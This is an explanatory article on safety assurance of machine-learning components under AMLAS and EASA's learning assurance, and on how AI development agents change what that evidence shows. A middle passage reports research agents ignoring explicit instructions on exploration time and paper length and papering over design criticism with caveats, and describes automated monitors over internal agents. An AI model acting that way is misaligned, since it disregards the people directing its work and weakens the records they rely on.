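# Assuring machine-learning components when AI systems do the development: AMLAS and EASA learning assurance

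## Safety cases, development assurance and automated model building

Machine-learning assurance is the practice of showing, with evidence, that a component trained on data is safe enough for a system in which failure can injure people. The component might be a car's pedestrian detector, a cockpit advisory tool or a program that screens X-rays for cancer. Researchers at the University of York published one framework, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), in 2021. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed another, called learning assurance, which consists of planned activities that give confidence in a component's data, training and testing. Both describe work that teams of people do, with engineers writing requirements, collecting data, choosing a model and recording why they chose it.

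Programs now do part of that work. Some try thousands of model designs and keep whichever scores best. Others, built on large language models, write the training code, run it and pick the next experiment. Anyone building or judging a safety argument for such a component must work out which parts of the frameworks still hold when no engineer made the choices the paperwork describes.

### Safety cases and how to draw them

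A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A case that a vehicle is safe on paved roads doesn't support driving it on rough ground, where it may be dangerous. In rail, aviation and several other industries, a regulator may withhold permission to operate a system until it accepts the argument.

Gaps are often hard to spot in long prose arguments, so engineers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s to show the argument as a diagram. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is the reasoning that connects a claim to its support. A circle holds evidence, such as a test report. A rounded box at the side holds context, which is the definitions and conditions that fix the claim's meaning.

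Suppose a detector looks at images from a car's camera and reports whether a pedestrian is present, and its engineers need it to be right on at least 93 images in every 100, an accuracy of 0.93. Three boxes, from top to bottom, make a very small argument for it:

- Claim: the detector reaches an accuracy of at least 0.93 at pedestrian crossings.
- Strategy: argue from the detector's results on images that its developers never saw.
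- Evidence: the test report, with the accuracy on those images.

A context box beside the claim would specify the light, weather, camera and distance that "at pedestrian crossings" covers. Without it, tests on sunny afternoons could seem to support a claim about rain. The strategy is fragile because if the developers had seen the test images, or a program that built the detector had used them, the test report would look just as good but would no longer support the claim. GSN records this dependence so that a reviewer can challenge it, but does not make the argument sound.

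AMLAS works the same way at a larger scale. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts with a top-level claim that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined environment. It then splits the supporting argument into two branches, one about the component's development and one about its deployment. The argument explicitly assumes that engineers allocated the right requirements, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify that assumption. Even a perfect argument about the detector therefore doesn't show that the car is safe.

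### Development assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers can estimate how often a pump will wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in specification, design or coding, not wear. These mistakes stay hidden until the right combination of inputs exposes them. In a complex design, tests cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so testing alone cannot find most of the faults. Aviation therefore also requires development assurance, in which the applicant shows that the developers worked in a way that prevents mistakes and catches many of those that still occur, through written requirements, independent reviews and controlled changes.

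Full rigour for every component would cost too much, so the rigour required depends on how bad a failure would be. Engineers assign each component an assurance level, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the US and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and EASA both accept it. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D.

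Much of this depends on tracing, in which developers link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, and those to particular lines of code and to tests. A reviewer can follow the links down to check that the team implemented every requirement, or up to find code that isn't linked to any requirement and may do something nobody intended. Developers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code's statements and branches that their tests have run. Low coverage points them to untested or unnecessary code.

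*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explains why neither technique works for a neural network. A network's behaviour is determined by its weights, often millions of numbers learned from data, which people cannot interpret one by one. No engineer can point to the weights that implement "detect a pedestrian in a dark coat". The pedestrian detector does have source code, but most of it is generic multiplication and addition that would also run a network that recognises road signs, so tracing a requirement to those lines does not show whether the detector meets it.

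Coverage doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case can reach 100% coverage, which would take a large and careful set of tests for ordinary software.

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), produced jointly with EUROCAE, compared existing aerospace standards with typical machine-learning practice. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Regulators have responded partly by keeping machine learning away from the most critical functions. EASA announced that it would at first accept no machine-learning components at level A or B. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, a EUROCAE and SAE working group was drafting a joint machine-learning standard whose planned first release covered only levels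 C and D.

### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Process evidence concerns how developers made a component, while product evidence concerns the finished component and comes from tests, proofs, analysis or operation. For the pedestrian detector, process evidence includes the development log, where the team writes down its decisions and reasons, and a record that two people independently labelled every training image. The detector's accuracy on hidden images is product evidence.

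Safety engineers want both test evidence and process evidence because the two have different weaknesses. A test result is direct evidence about the component, but only under conditions like those of the test. A careful process gives some reason to expect sound behaviour in untested conditions, but this evidence is indirect. Careful teams still ship faults, and confidence that a given practice reduces them comes largely from experience with human teams.

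Regulators differ in how much weight they give to the development process and to the product. EASA's definition of learning assurance begins with "planned and systematic actions" to find and correct errors in learning, but it also covers performance, generalisation and robustness, which are properties of the product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report an FAA concern that the draft joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the deployed artefact. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements on measurable properties of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

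This difference of emphasis matters more when programs build the model. An assessor can test a detector on hidden images without knowing who or what built it, provided the builder never had access to those images. But when a search program keeps a network because it scored highest, there is no obvious counterpart to a log entry giving an engineer's reasons for choosing one network over another.

### Three degrees of automation

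Training sets a network's weights. The developer shows the network labelled examples, computes a number called the loss that measures how wrong its answers are, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The simplest update is *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *w* is the weights, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to each weight and *η* is the step size. Repeating this many times turns a network with random weights into a pedestrian detector.

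Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training that the update does not change. They include the step size *η* (usually called the learning rate), the number of images in each update, and the number of passes through the data. A bad choice can leave the detector short of 0.93 even when the data are sufficient to reach it.

The architecture is how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. It limits what the network can learn, how fast it runs on the car's computer and how easily an analyst can prove anything about it.

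Hyperparameter search is the least automated form of automated model building. A developer lists the values to try and chooses a score to maximise. A program then trains a model for each combination and keeps the one that scores best on internal test data, which developers hold back from training to compare candidates. For example, three learning rates, four update sizes and five training lengths require 60 runs. Better programs use early results to choose later combinations. AutoML (automated machine learning) tools also search over ways to prepare the data and types of model.

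Neural architecture search applies the idea to the network's layout. The developer defines building blocks and rules for joining them, and the program proposes networks, scores them and proposes more. The number of candidates grows quickly. Ten layers with five options each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, networks. Search programs therefore sample the candidates instead of training them all, and often rank them after a shortened training run, which may not predict the result of full training.

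Development agents automate more of model building than the other methods. An agent, usually built on a large language model, starts with a goal in ordinary language and access to a computer. It writes the code, runs the training, processes the results and chooses the next step. Nobody lists the candidates in advance, and unless its permissions prevent it, the agent can change the data preparation or the scoring script as easily as the learning rate.

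| Degree of automation | What a person fixes beforehand | What the program chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search and AutoML | Ranges of settings, types of model, the score | Settings, sometimes the model type and data preparation |
| Neural architecture search | Building blocks, rules for joining them, the score | The architecture |
| Development agent | The goal, the budget, the permissions | Code, experiments, handling of data, when to stop |

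Some real systems fall between these categories. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. The agent is free to change the code, but its objective is fixed, as in a hyperparameter search.

### How much of AI development programs did in 2026

The most detailed laboratory figures come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26%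 of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI does most of the task itself from a broad instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, "collaborates", or above, and none was at AL5.

The method calls for some caution because Claude models did some of the work and also graded how automated it was. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records. Claude then studied how staff and models had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels.

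Supervision can also involve very different amounts of human attention. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. Automated monitors checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, while about 50 high-priority cases a week went to people. These monitors are meant to catch dangerous behaviour by agents, whereas finding a poorly chosen training set takes somebody who reviews the engineering. That kind of review is getting scarce, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new bottleneck inside the company.

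Records can also omit AI's role in development. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped carry out the later stages of training on a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the company's models and their safety testing, does not mention this contribution. In a safety-critical project, such an omission would leave the development log incomplete.

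Outside evidence is more limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, that since October 2025 benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, used largely as an assistant to researchers who remained in control. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

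Kirgis and colleagues ran a small but more open test. They took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credit for computing hardware. The agents did all of the engineering, which included debugging hardware environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished manuscripts. The papers' own authors graded the manuscripts and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experimental choices "bizarre", and the other objected to a sweeping conclusion drawn from a few failed attempts. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, failed in much the same way.

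Five runs, including two pilots, are too few for firm conclusions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. For assurance, though, the pattern of failures is more useful than the verdict. The agents dropped hypotheses after underpowered tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats without changing it. They also ignored explicit instructions on exploration time and paper length. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, meaning hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents' code reproduced every number.

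An agent may still build the pedestrian detector without difficulty. Raising accuracy to 0.93 is a task with a fixed, checkable score, and Kirgis and colleagues cite several such tasks on which agents have beaten expert humans. But they observed that agents were weak at judging whether data are adequate and whether evidence supports a conclusion, and a safety case depends on those judgements.

All these figures describe laboratories that build general-purpose AI models, and they do not apply to avionics or car makers. The aviation precedent that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in most detail is a far more modest project, a compact neural network built by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is classified at level D because the pilot always makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design and operating conditions, its data and training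 procedure, and its test results, and the two agreed on how that evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA required the network to meet the full rigour of level D.

None of the cases that Bezzecchi and colleagues discuss involves a component built by development agents. This is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because they were comparing regulators and wrote when EASA still expected its first machine-learning approvals by the end of 2025. An applicant who brought such a component to the FAA by the same route as Collins would, like Collins, have to account for the training tools and parameter choices, including choices that no engineer had made.

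## What AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance require

AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance cover much the same work, from safety requirements to the finished component in its vehicle, but organize it differently. AMLAS consists of six linked argument templates, which developers fill in with evidence to build a safety case. Learning assurance is a set of numbered objectives, and the applicant shows EASA how it has met each one.

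The pedestrian detector can serve as an example for both AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance, although EASA has no authority over cars. The detector is now part of a self-driving car approaching a crossing. It must reach an accuracy of 0.93 and place each person within 5 pixels of their true position in the image. Hawkins and colleagues give both figures as examples of how to write a requirement, not as recommended thresholds.

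### The six stages of AMLAS

In each AMLAS stage, the team carries out set activities, writes set documents and then completes an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks. The team fills the blanks with the name of its component and references to its documents, which AMLAS labels with letters. The completed patterns together form the safety case. The stages run alongside development, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one gives a poor result.

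| Stage | Activity | Main documents | Claim they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Give the component its share of the system's safety requirements | Allocated safety requirements (E) | The component satisfies those requirements in its defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements and validate these | Machine-learning safety requirements (H), validation results (J) | The measurable requirements keep the original intent, and the model meets them |
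| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check data | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M), three data sets (N, O, P), data generation log (Q), validation results (S) | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Learning | Train candidates, test them, choose one | Development log (U), model (V), internal test results (X) | The way the team developed the model is sufficient |
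| 5. Verification | Check the chosen model with hidden data or proofs | Verification results (Z), verification log (AA) | The model meets each requirement, and the checks were independent |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test it there | Erroneous behaviour log (DD), integration test results (FF) | The allocated requirements still hold in the working system |

Scoping starts with safety engineers studying how the whole car could hurt somebody. They find that a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, and make the detector partly responsible for preventing it. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, the detector must find pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The engineers write this requirement without referring to neural networks or metrics, because it has to hold whatever technology they choose later.

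How much the detector must do depends on the rest of the system. If a radar that uses no machine learning also covers the crossing, the detector may need less assurance. If the design relies on a driver to step in, the engineers must allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) set numerical requirements for a stop-sign detector. They start from the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which a team might set by comparison with a careful human driver, and then consider how many signs the car will meet in that distance. With invented figures, if one miss in 1,000 miles is acceptable and the car meets 200 signs, it can miss one sign in 200. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the detector can fail on some frames without the car missing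 the sign. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They limit false reports because a car that brakes for no reason could be hit from behind.

In stage 2 the team translates the allocated requirements into ones that developers can measure on a model. For the pedestrian detector, the requirement to find pedestrians becomes an accuracy of 0.93, and the requirement to position them correctly becomes a tolerance of 5 pixels. The team must always include robustness requirements, which specify how the model should perform on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. The detector, for example, has to work across the defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

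Each translation needs a justification. To judge whether a 5-pixel error is safe, somebody has to convert it into a distance on the road. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5-pixel error at 50 metres is 25 centimetres across the road, and the team can then ask whether the car would still brake correctly.

Accuracy needs more care, because if the crossing is empty in 93 of every 100 frames, a program that always answers "nobody there" scores 0.93 without ever finding a pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on one measure for this sort of reason, and a sound set of requirements for the detector would limit missed pedestrians and false alarms separately. Paterson and colleagues repeat the warning but then combine their three stop-sign requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score reflects missed objects, false reports and the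 overlap between predicted and true positions. A model could reach 0.90 by doing well on two of these and worse on the third, so the team has to show that a model that reaches 0.90 also meets each of the original requirements.

Domain experts can validate the measurable requirements by reviewing them. The team can also simulate a car whose detector meets them and check whether the car behaves safely. Both methods test the requirements before a model exists.

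#### Data and model learning

Data act as much of a learned component's specification, so stage 3 starts with written requirements for the data. AMLAS names four properties:

- Relevance: the images resemble what the car will see, taken from the height at which it carries its camera and not from above.
- Completeness: they cover the conditions in the requirements, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting.
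- Accuracy: the labels follow one rule, for example about where to mark a pedestrian who is partly behind a van.
- Balance: each class, and each group or condition that matters, has enough examples.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a model for predicting acute kidney failure, whose training data came from a population that was 93.6% male. Labels matter as much as balance. In a study they cite, an eye-disease model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of majority vote.

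It soon becomes impossible for a dataset to cover every combination of conditions. Hawkins and colleagues count the combinations for a road-sign classifier with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, and get 16,856. A team can search for combinations that have no images, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. For each gap, it then has to collect more images or explain in the data validation results why the gap is acceptable. The team records its reasons for earlier decisions about collecting, processing and supplementing the images in the data generation log. For the pedestrian detector, the team might reuse JAAD, an open set of labelled road-crossing videos. JAAD covers many poses but a limited range of crossings, and the team would have to justify using it.

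The team produces three data sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. The verification data stay hidden until the developers think a model is fit for release. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic but difficult cases that might break the model, such as fog, ice and headlights together. Paterson and colleagues add that these data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to contain too many hard cases.

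In stage 4 the developers choose a type of model, train candidates with different hyperparameters and test each one on the internal test data. The development log must record and justify the key decisions, including the choice of software tools. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' sample entries, the developers explain that they stopped training early, once the loss had settled, to avoid overfitting, which is when a model learns the quirks of its training data and does badly on new data.

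Several candidate models may pass. Suppose one detector misses 3% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 4% of empty frames, while another misses 2% and raises a false alarm on 6%. Neither is better on both counts, so somebody must weigh missed pedestrians against needless braking and record the reason for the choice. Training also involves chance, as Paterson and colleagues note, so even candidates with the same settings will differ.

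The argument for this stage has four supporting claims. Internal test results support the claim that the selected model meets its requirements. The other three claims are that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. The development log is the only evidence for these three, so they can be no stronger than the reasons recorded there.

#### Verification and deployment

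In stage 5 the team checks every machine-learning safety requirement by testing, proof or both. The verifiers must be sufficiently independent of the developers, and more critical components need more independence, which can extend to separate teams or organisations. The verification log records how the verifiers kept their data from leaking.

A proof covers every input in a stated region, not just the inputs somebody tested. It is hard to state a region that corresponds to real driving conditions. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof may guarantee that one image keeps its label when each pixel changes by less than 0.06, which is little evidence that the detector works in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest using DeepCert, a tool that models fog as the disturbance. In their example, the sign detector meets its performance requirement up to a fog level of 0.5 on the tool's scale.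 The team then has to show that fog won't be thicker than that in normal operation. Paterson and colleagues also caution that proofs of this kind don't yet scale to the networks in many industrial products.

Stage 6 covers integrating the model into the car. The 2021 guidance has the team predict the model's errors, record them in the erroneous behaviour log and design the system to tolerate them. A pedestrian who vanishes for two frames has probably passed behind something, so the car can keep track of them. The car can also take the majority answer over several frames. If the detector is wrong on 7% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five frames is wrong about 0.3% of the time. Real errors often aren't independent, because a dark coat at dusk is as hard to see in the fifth frame as in the first. The 0.3% is therefore a best case, and the team needs integration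 tests to find out how much worse the car does.

The system must also check that the assumptions behind its verification still hold. If the team verified the detector only in daylight, the car has to measure the light and hand control back to the driver when the light fades. Paterson and colleagues reworked this stage around a validation report on the platform and a deployment assumptions log, which covers hardware, software libraries and expected inputs. In their example, the developers must store the stop-sign model's weights at lower precision to fit the model on the car's computer. They then rerun the verification on that computer, because the compressed model may perform worse.

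Monitoring can also reveal that the original analysis was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI aid for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the diseased tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard at the design stage. When clinical use exposed it, the team went back to its hazard analysis, the starting point of stage 1.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment recommender, a wildfire alert system and pedestrian emergency braking. Hawkins, the lead author of the AMLAS guidance, also led the wildfire study, while researchers outside York carried out the braking study. These studies show that teams can follow the method, but they don't measure whether components made that way have fewer accidents. Paterson and colleagues list open questions that include how to set precise metrics for safety requirements and how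 to justify data requirements on safety grounds. They also limit the work to conventional models such as image classifiers, which excludes components built on large language models.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA sets out its objectives in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. AINonline (2024) reported the release of Issue 02 in March 2024 and noted that EASA wants to keep humans involved in AI developments and overseeing them. The levels in the title describe what the AI does and are separate from assurance levels A to E. A Level 1 application assists a person, and a Level 2 application works with a person as part of a team. For many objectives, EASA gives an "anticipated means of compliance", a way an applicant could meet the objective.

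Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA turns the V into a W because a learned component needs two rounds of building and checking. In the first round, the team prepares data, trains a model and verifies it. In the second, it converts the trained model into an inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, and verifies that too. Ordinary development assurance still governs the upper part of the W, and a parallel V covers the parts of the system that use no machine learning.

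#### Planning, requirements and data

The applicant first writes a learning assurance plan that describes every step and how it will meet each objective (DA-01). It then captures the component's requirements (DA-02), which cover safety, information security, functions and interfaces, as well as operational needs such as recording data and detecting inputs unlike those the model learned from.

Under objective DA-03, the applicant lists the parameters of the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the component is designed to work, and traces them to the conditions in which the whole system operates. For the pedestrian detector, the parameters might be light, rain, distance, and sensor properties such as contrast and blur from vibration. Their limits can depend on one another, so the maximum distance might shrink as rain gets heavier. The component's domain can be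 narrower than the system's. If the car drives in all weathers but the detector's domain excludes fog, another part of the car has to handle fog.

EASA expects the team to revise the domain during development, and it allows a stopping rule based on the model reaching its required performance. A team could therefore bring a weak detector up to 0.93 by removing difficult conditions from its domain. That would be honest if the system's designers knew about it and covered the gap.

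For DA-07, the validation of requirements, EASA expects experts in the affected system and in the component's development to review whether the domain's parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. Derived requirements arise during development and may not trace to any higher-level requirement. The applicant must pass these to the people responsible for the system's safety assessment (DA-08 and DA-09).

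DA-04 covers data quality requirements. The applicant sets out how relevant, accurate, complete and representative the data must be, how annotators should label them, and how to protect them from corruption. The applicant must also state how independent the training, validation and test sets must be, and be able to trace the data from their origin through every later operation.

The seven data management objectives (DM-01 to DM-07) put these requirements into practice. The applicant collects data to match the design domain, checks the labels, defines and documents each preparation step, splits the data into three sets and verifies the result. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. With four light conditions, three kinds of weather and five distance bands, the detector's domain has 60 cells. The team would look for cells with few or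 no pedestrians. EASA's research project MLEAP found that such assessments need several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. Counting also misses any factor not used to define the cells, and EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

The two frameworks use different names for data sets. EASA's validation data are used to compare models during training, which is largely the purpose of AMLAS's internal test data. EASA's test data correspond to AMLAS's verification data and are used to check the trained model and later the inference model. If a poor test result leads the team to change the data or training settings, the test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new one.

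#### What the learning objectives ask for

EASA's 15 learning management objectives, LM-01 to LM-15, cover the steps from choosing a model to freezing a description of the trained model. The table lists what the applicant must record, using the means of compliance where an objective is brief.

| Objective | What the applicant records |
|---|---|
| LM-01 | The model's architecture, including any sub-models |
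| LM-02 | Requirements for learning: model family and selection, learning algorithm, explainability, activation functions, loss function and its link to the performance metrics, acceptable bias, variance, stability and robustness, training hardware and software, how the weights start, hyperparameters, expected performance on all three data sets |
| LM-03 | How far it relies on the training environment, and the qualification that justifies this |
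| LM-04 | Numerical bounds on generalisation |
| LM-05 | Training results, with loss and error curves and performance on validation data |
| LM-06 | Any later optimisation, such as removing connections or lowering the weights' precision, and its effect |
| LM-07 | How it balanced bias and variance in choosing the model family, and evidence that training is reproducible |
| LM-08 | That the selected model's bias and variance meet the requirements |
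| LM-09 | Performance on test data, which goes back to the safety assessment |
| LM-10 | Tests of the trained model against its requirements |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability |
| LM-12 | Checks that the trained model is stable across the whole design domain |
| LM-13 | Checks of robustness in adverse conditions |
| LM-14 | Whether the test data bear out the generalisation bounds |
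| LM-15 | A description of the resulting model |

Before formal training starts, the applicant describes in its planning documents how it selected and validated the LM-02 requirements. The objective depends on somebody being able to give reasons for them. The applicant must also confirm that the component won't go on learning in service, a practice EASA doesn't accept at this stage. LM-03 matters when development software does work that nobody checks in full.

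A model family has high bias if it is too simple to capture the pattern, so its models make errors even on the training data. It has high variance if it is so flexible that the result depends heavily on which examples are in the training set. EASA notes that developers usually select the model with the lowest validation error, but it allows a simpler model with higher bias if that model meets its performance requirements. Simpler models are often easier to train and explain. LM-11 addresses a related weakness, which is that results can vary between training runs. For the detector, the team could train the same design ten times from different random starting weights and check whether every run reaches 0.93. If only two do, those results may be due to luck, and the training method may not be dependable.

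LM-04 is the most mathematical of the objectives. The generalisation gap *G* is the difference between a model's error on the data used to develop it and its expected error in operation. A bound is a statement that the gap is probably small:

*P*(*G* < *ε*) > 1 − *δ*

Here *ε* is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and *δ* is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. Statistical learning theory supplies such bounds from the number of training examples *n* and a measure of the model family's flexibility, its VC dimension *d*. The version that EASA prints is

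*G* < √((*d* · log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/*δ*)) / *n*)

With natural logarithms, a modest *d* of 10,000, *n* = 100,000 images and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 0.55. It therefore allows a detector with 93% accuracy in training to be right less than half the time in operation. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

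Meanwhile, it points applicants to bounds that they can obtain in the testing phase and that don't depend on the model's complexity. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, implies that with about 15,000 test images there is less than a 5% chance that the detector's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than 0.01. A score of 0.94 on those images would therefore support a claim of 0.93. The calculation assumes that the images are independent draws from the conditions of use and that they played no part in choosing the detector. AMLAS-style verification data don't meet the first assumption, because they deliberately over-represent hard cases. A team following both frameworks would benefit from keeping two hidden test sets, a representative one for the bound and a difficult one for finding failures.

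For LM-13, one of the later learning objectives, EASA also expects tests to cover rare and extreme conditions inside the design domain, inputs from outside it, and adversarial cases that are not based on any requirement but may still disrupt the model.

#### Implementation and configuration management

The trained model must be converted into an inference model that runs on the target computer. The applicant sets requirements for the conversion, including processing time, memory and how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's (IMP-01). It validates those requirements and the model description (IMP-02), passes any derived requirements to the system's safety assessment (IMP-03), and shows how each conversion or optimisation affects the model's behaviour (IMP-04). It must also identify the software and hardware that perform the conversion. For the detector, the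 team might allow the inference model's position to differ from the trained model's by one pixel, but it would have to count that pixel against the limit of 5.

All of this depends on configuration management, which means controlling and recording which version of each item the team used. EASA advises strict version control for models, so that only tested and approved ones reach operation. Under its data objectives, the applicant should also be able to trace each data set to its source through every intermediate version, and show that each operation on it is reproducible. If someone finds wrong labels in a batch of the detector's night images, the team can use these records to tell which models learned from the batch and which test results it affected.

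### Assurance levels and how the frameworks differ

In the concept paper's chapter on proportionality, EASA adjusts the objectives to the risk of the application, much as DO-178C sets fewer objectives for level D software than for level A. It adjusts the information-security objectives separately. For example, applicants at higher levels must apply the definition of data-set independence strictly, but for a low-criticality component EASA suggests that it could accept some test data that also appear in the training or validation data. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA expects test data for safety-related applications to share no data point with the other sets, so an applicant would be unwise to count on the relaxation without asking.

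EASA also permits more at lower levels. It initially limits unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, to level D and its equivalents outside the aircraft, partly because generalisation bounds may be harder to establish for this kind of learning.

AMLAS has no graded levels of its own. The team adjusts independence to the component's criticality and defends the choice in its argument.

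| Matter | AMLAS | EASA learning assurance |
|---|---|---|
| What the team delivers | A safety argument with evidence | Evidence against numbered objectives |
| Reasons for the choice of model | Development log | Learning requirements (LM-02), bias and variance (LM-07) |
| Final data set | Hidden from developers, rich in hard cases | Separate from the other sets, representative of the design domain |
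| Generalisation | Tests on unseen data, sometimes proofs | The same, and a numerical bound (LM-04, LM-14) |
| Repeatable training | No separate requirement | Evidence required (LM-07, LM-11) |
| Adjustment for risk | Team justifies its degree of independence | Objectives vary with risk |

AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance fit together fairly well. An applicant could use AMLAS documents as evidence for many of EASA's objectives, with the verification results supporting LM-09 to LM-13, but would have to add the bound and the evidence of reproducibility. An applicant who started with EASA's objectives would lack AMLAS's explicit chain of claims, which lets a reviewer see what else fails when one piece of evidence is wrong.

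### Legal standing in late 2026

Neither framework is law. The University of York offers AMLAS as guidance, though Paterson and colleagues report that it has informed documents on safe AI for the UK's defence ministry and health service, as well as work on an automotive standard. EASA states that Issue 02 isn't definitive guidance and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. Issue 02 still has practical force because EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses in an individual certification project. An applicant may then have to answer to the objectives even though no regulation contains them.

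In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The specifications would apply first in the aviation domains that the Act names, and possibly in other domains later. They place no duty on applicants unless EASA adopts them.

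EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. The announced change widens the scope of learning assurance to include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. The new issue also covers Level 3 applications, where the human may supervise from a distance or be absent. EASA's announcement lists no change to the objectives for supervised models such as the pedestrian detector. An applicant should check whether EASA has issued a final version before fixing its plan under DA-01.

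The industry standard is the joint EUROCAE and SAE document that Bezzecchi and colleagues described as a draft for levels C and D. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans supporting information, use cases and a gap analysis for reinforcement learning by June 2027. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would complete its means of compliance partly from this standard, so some of the detail applicants need for objectives like LM-04 may not be settled until after the standard is published.

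## Which steps presume a human developer

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS for safety engineers and machine-learning developers, while EASA addresses its objectives to "the applicant", the company seeking approval. If that company hands the pedestrian detector to a development agent with a budget, a folder of images and an instruction to reach 0.93, the agent can produce nearly every document that either framework lists. An assessor must then work out which ones still support the claims based on them.

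A step can presume a human developer if its text mentions people or something only people have. Even if the text mentions no people, the step can presume one if its evidence persuades a reviewer because of something a human developer put into it. Other steps don't presume a human developer. For example, a score on hidden images is worth the same whoever started the test.

In AMLAS, "shall" marks what a team must do, and notes and examples only clarify those requirements. A mention of experts in a note, or in one of EASA's anticipated means of compliance, is therefore less binding than one in a requirement.

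### Four jobs of the human developer

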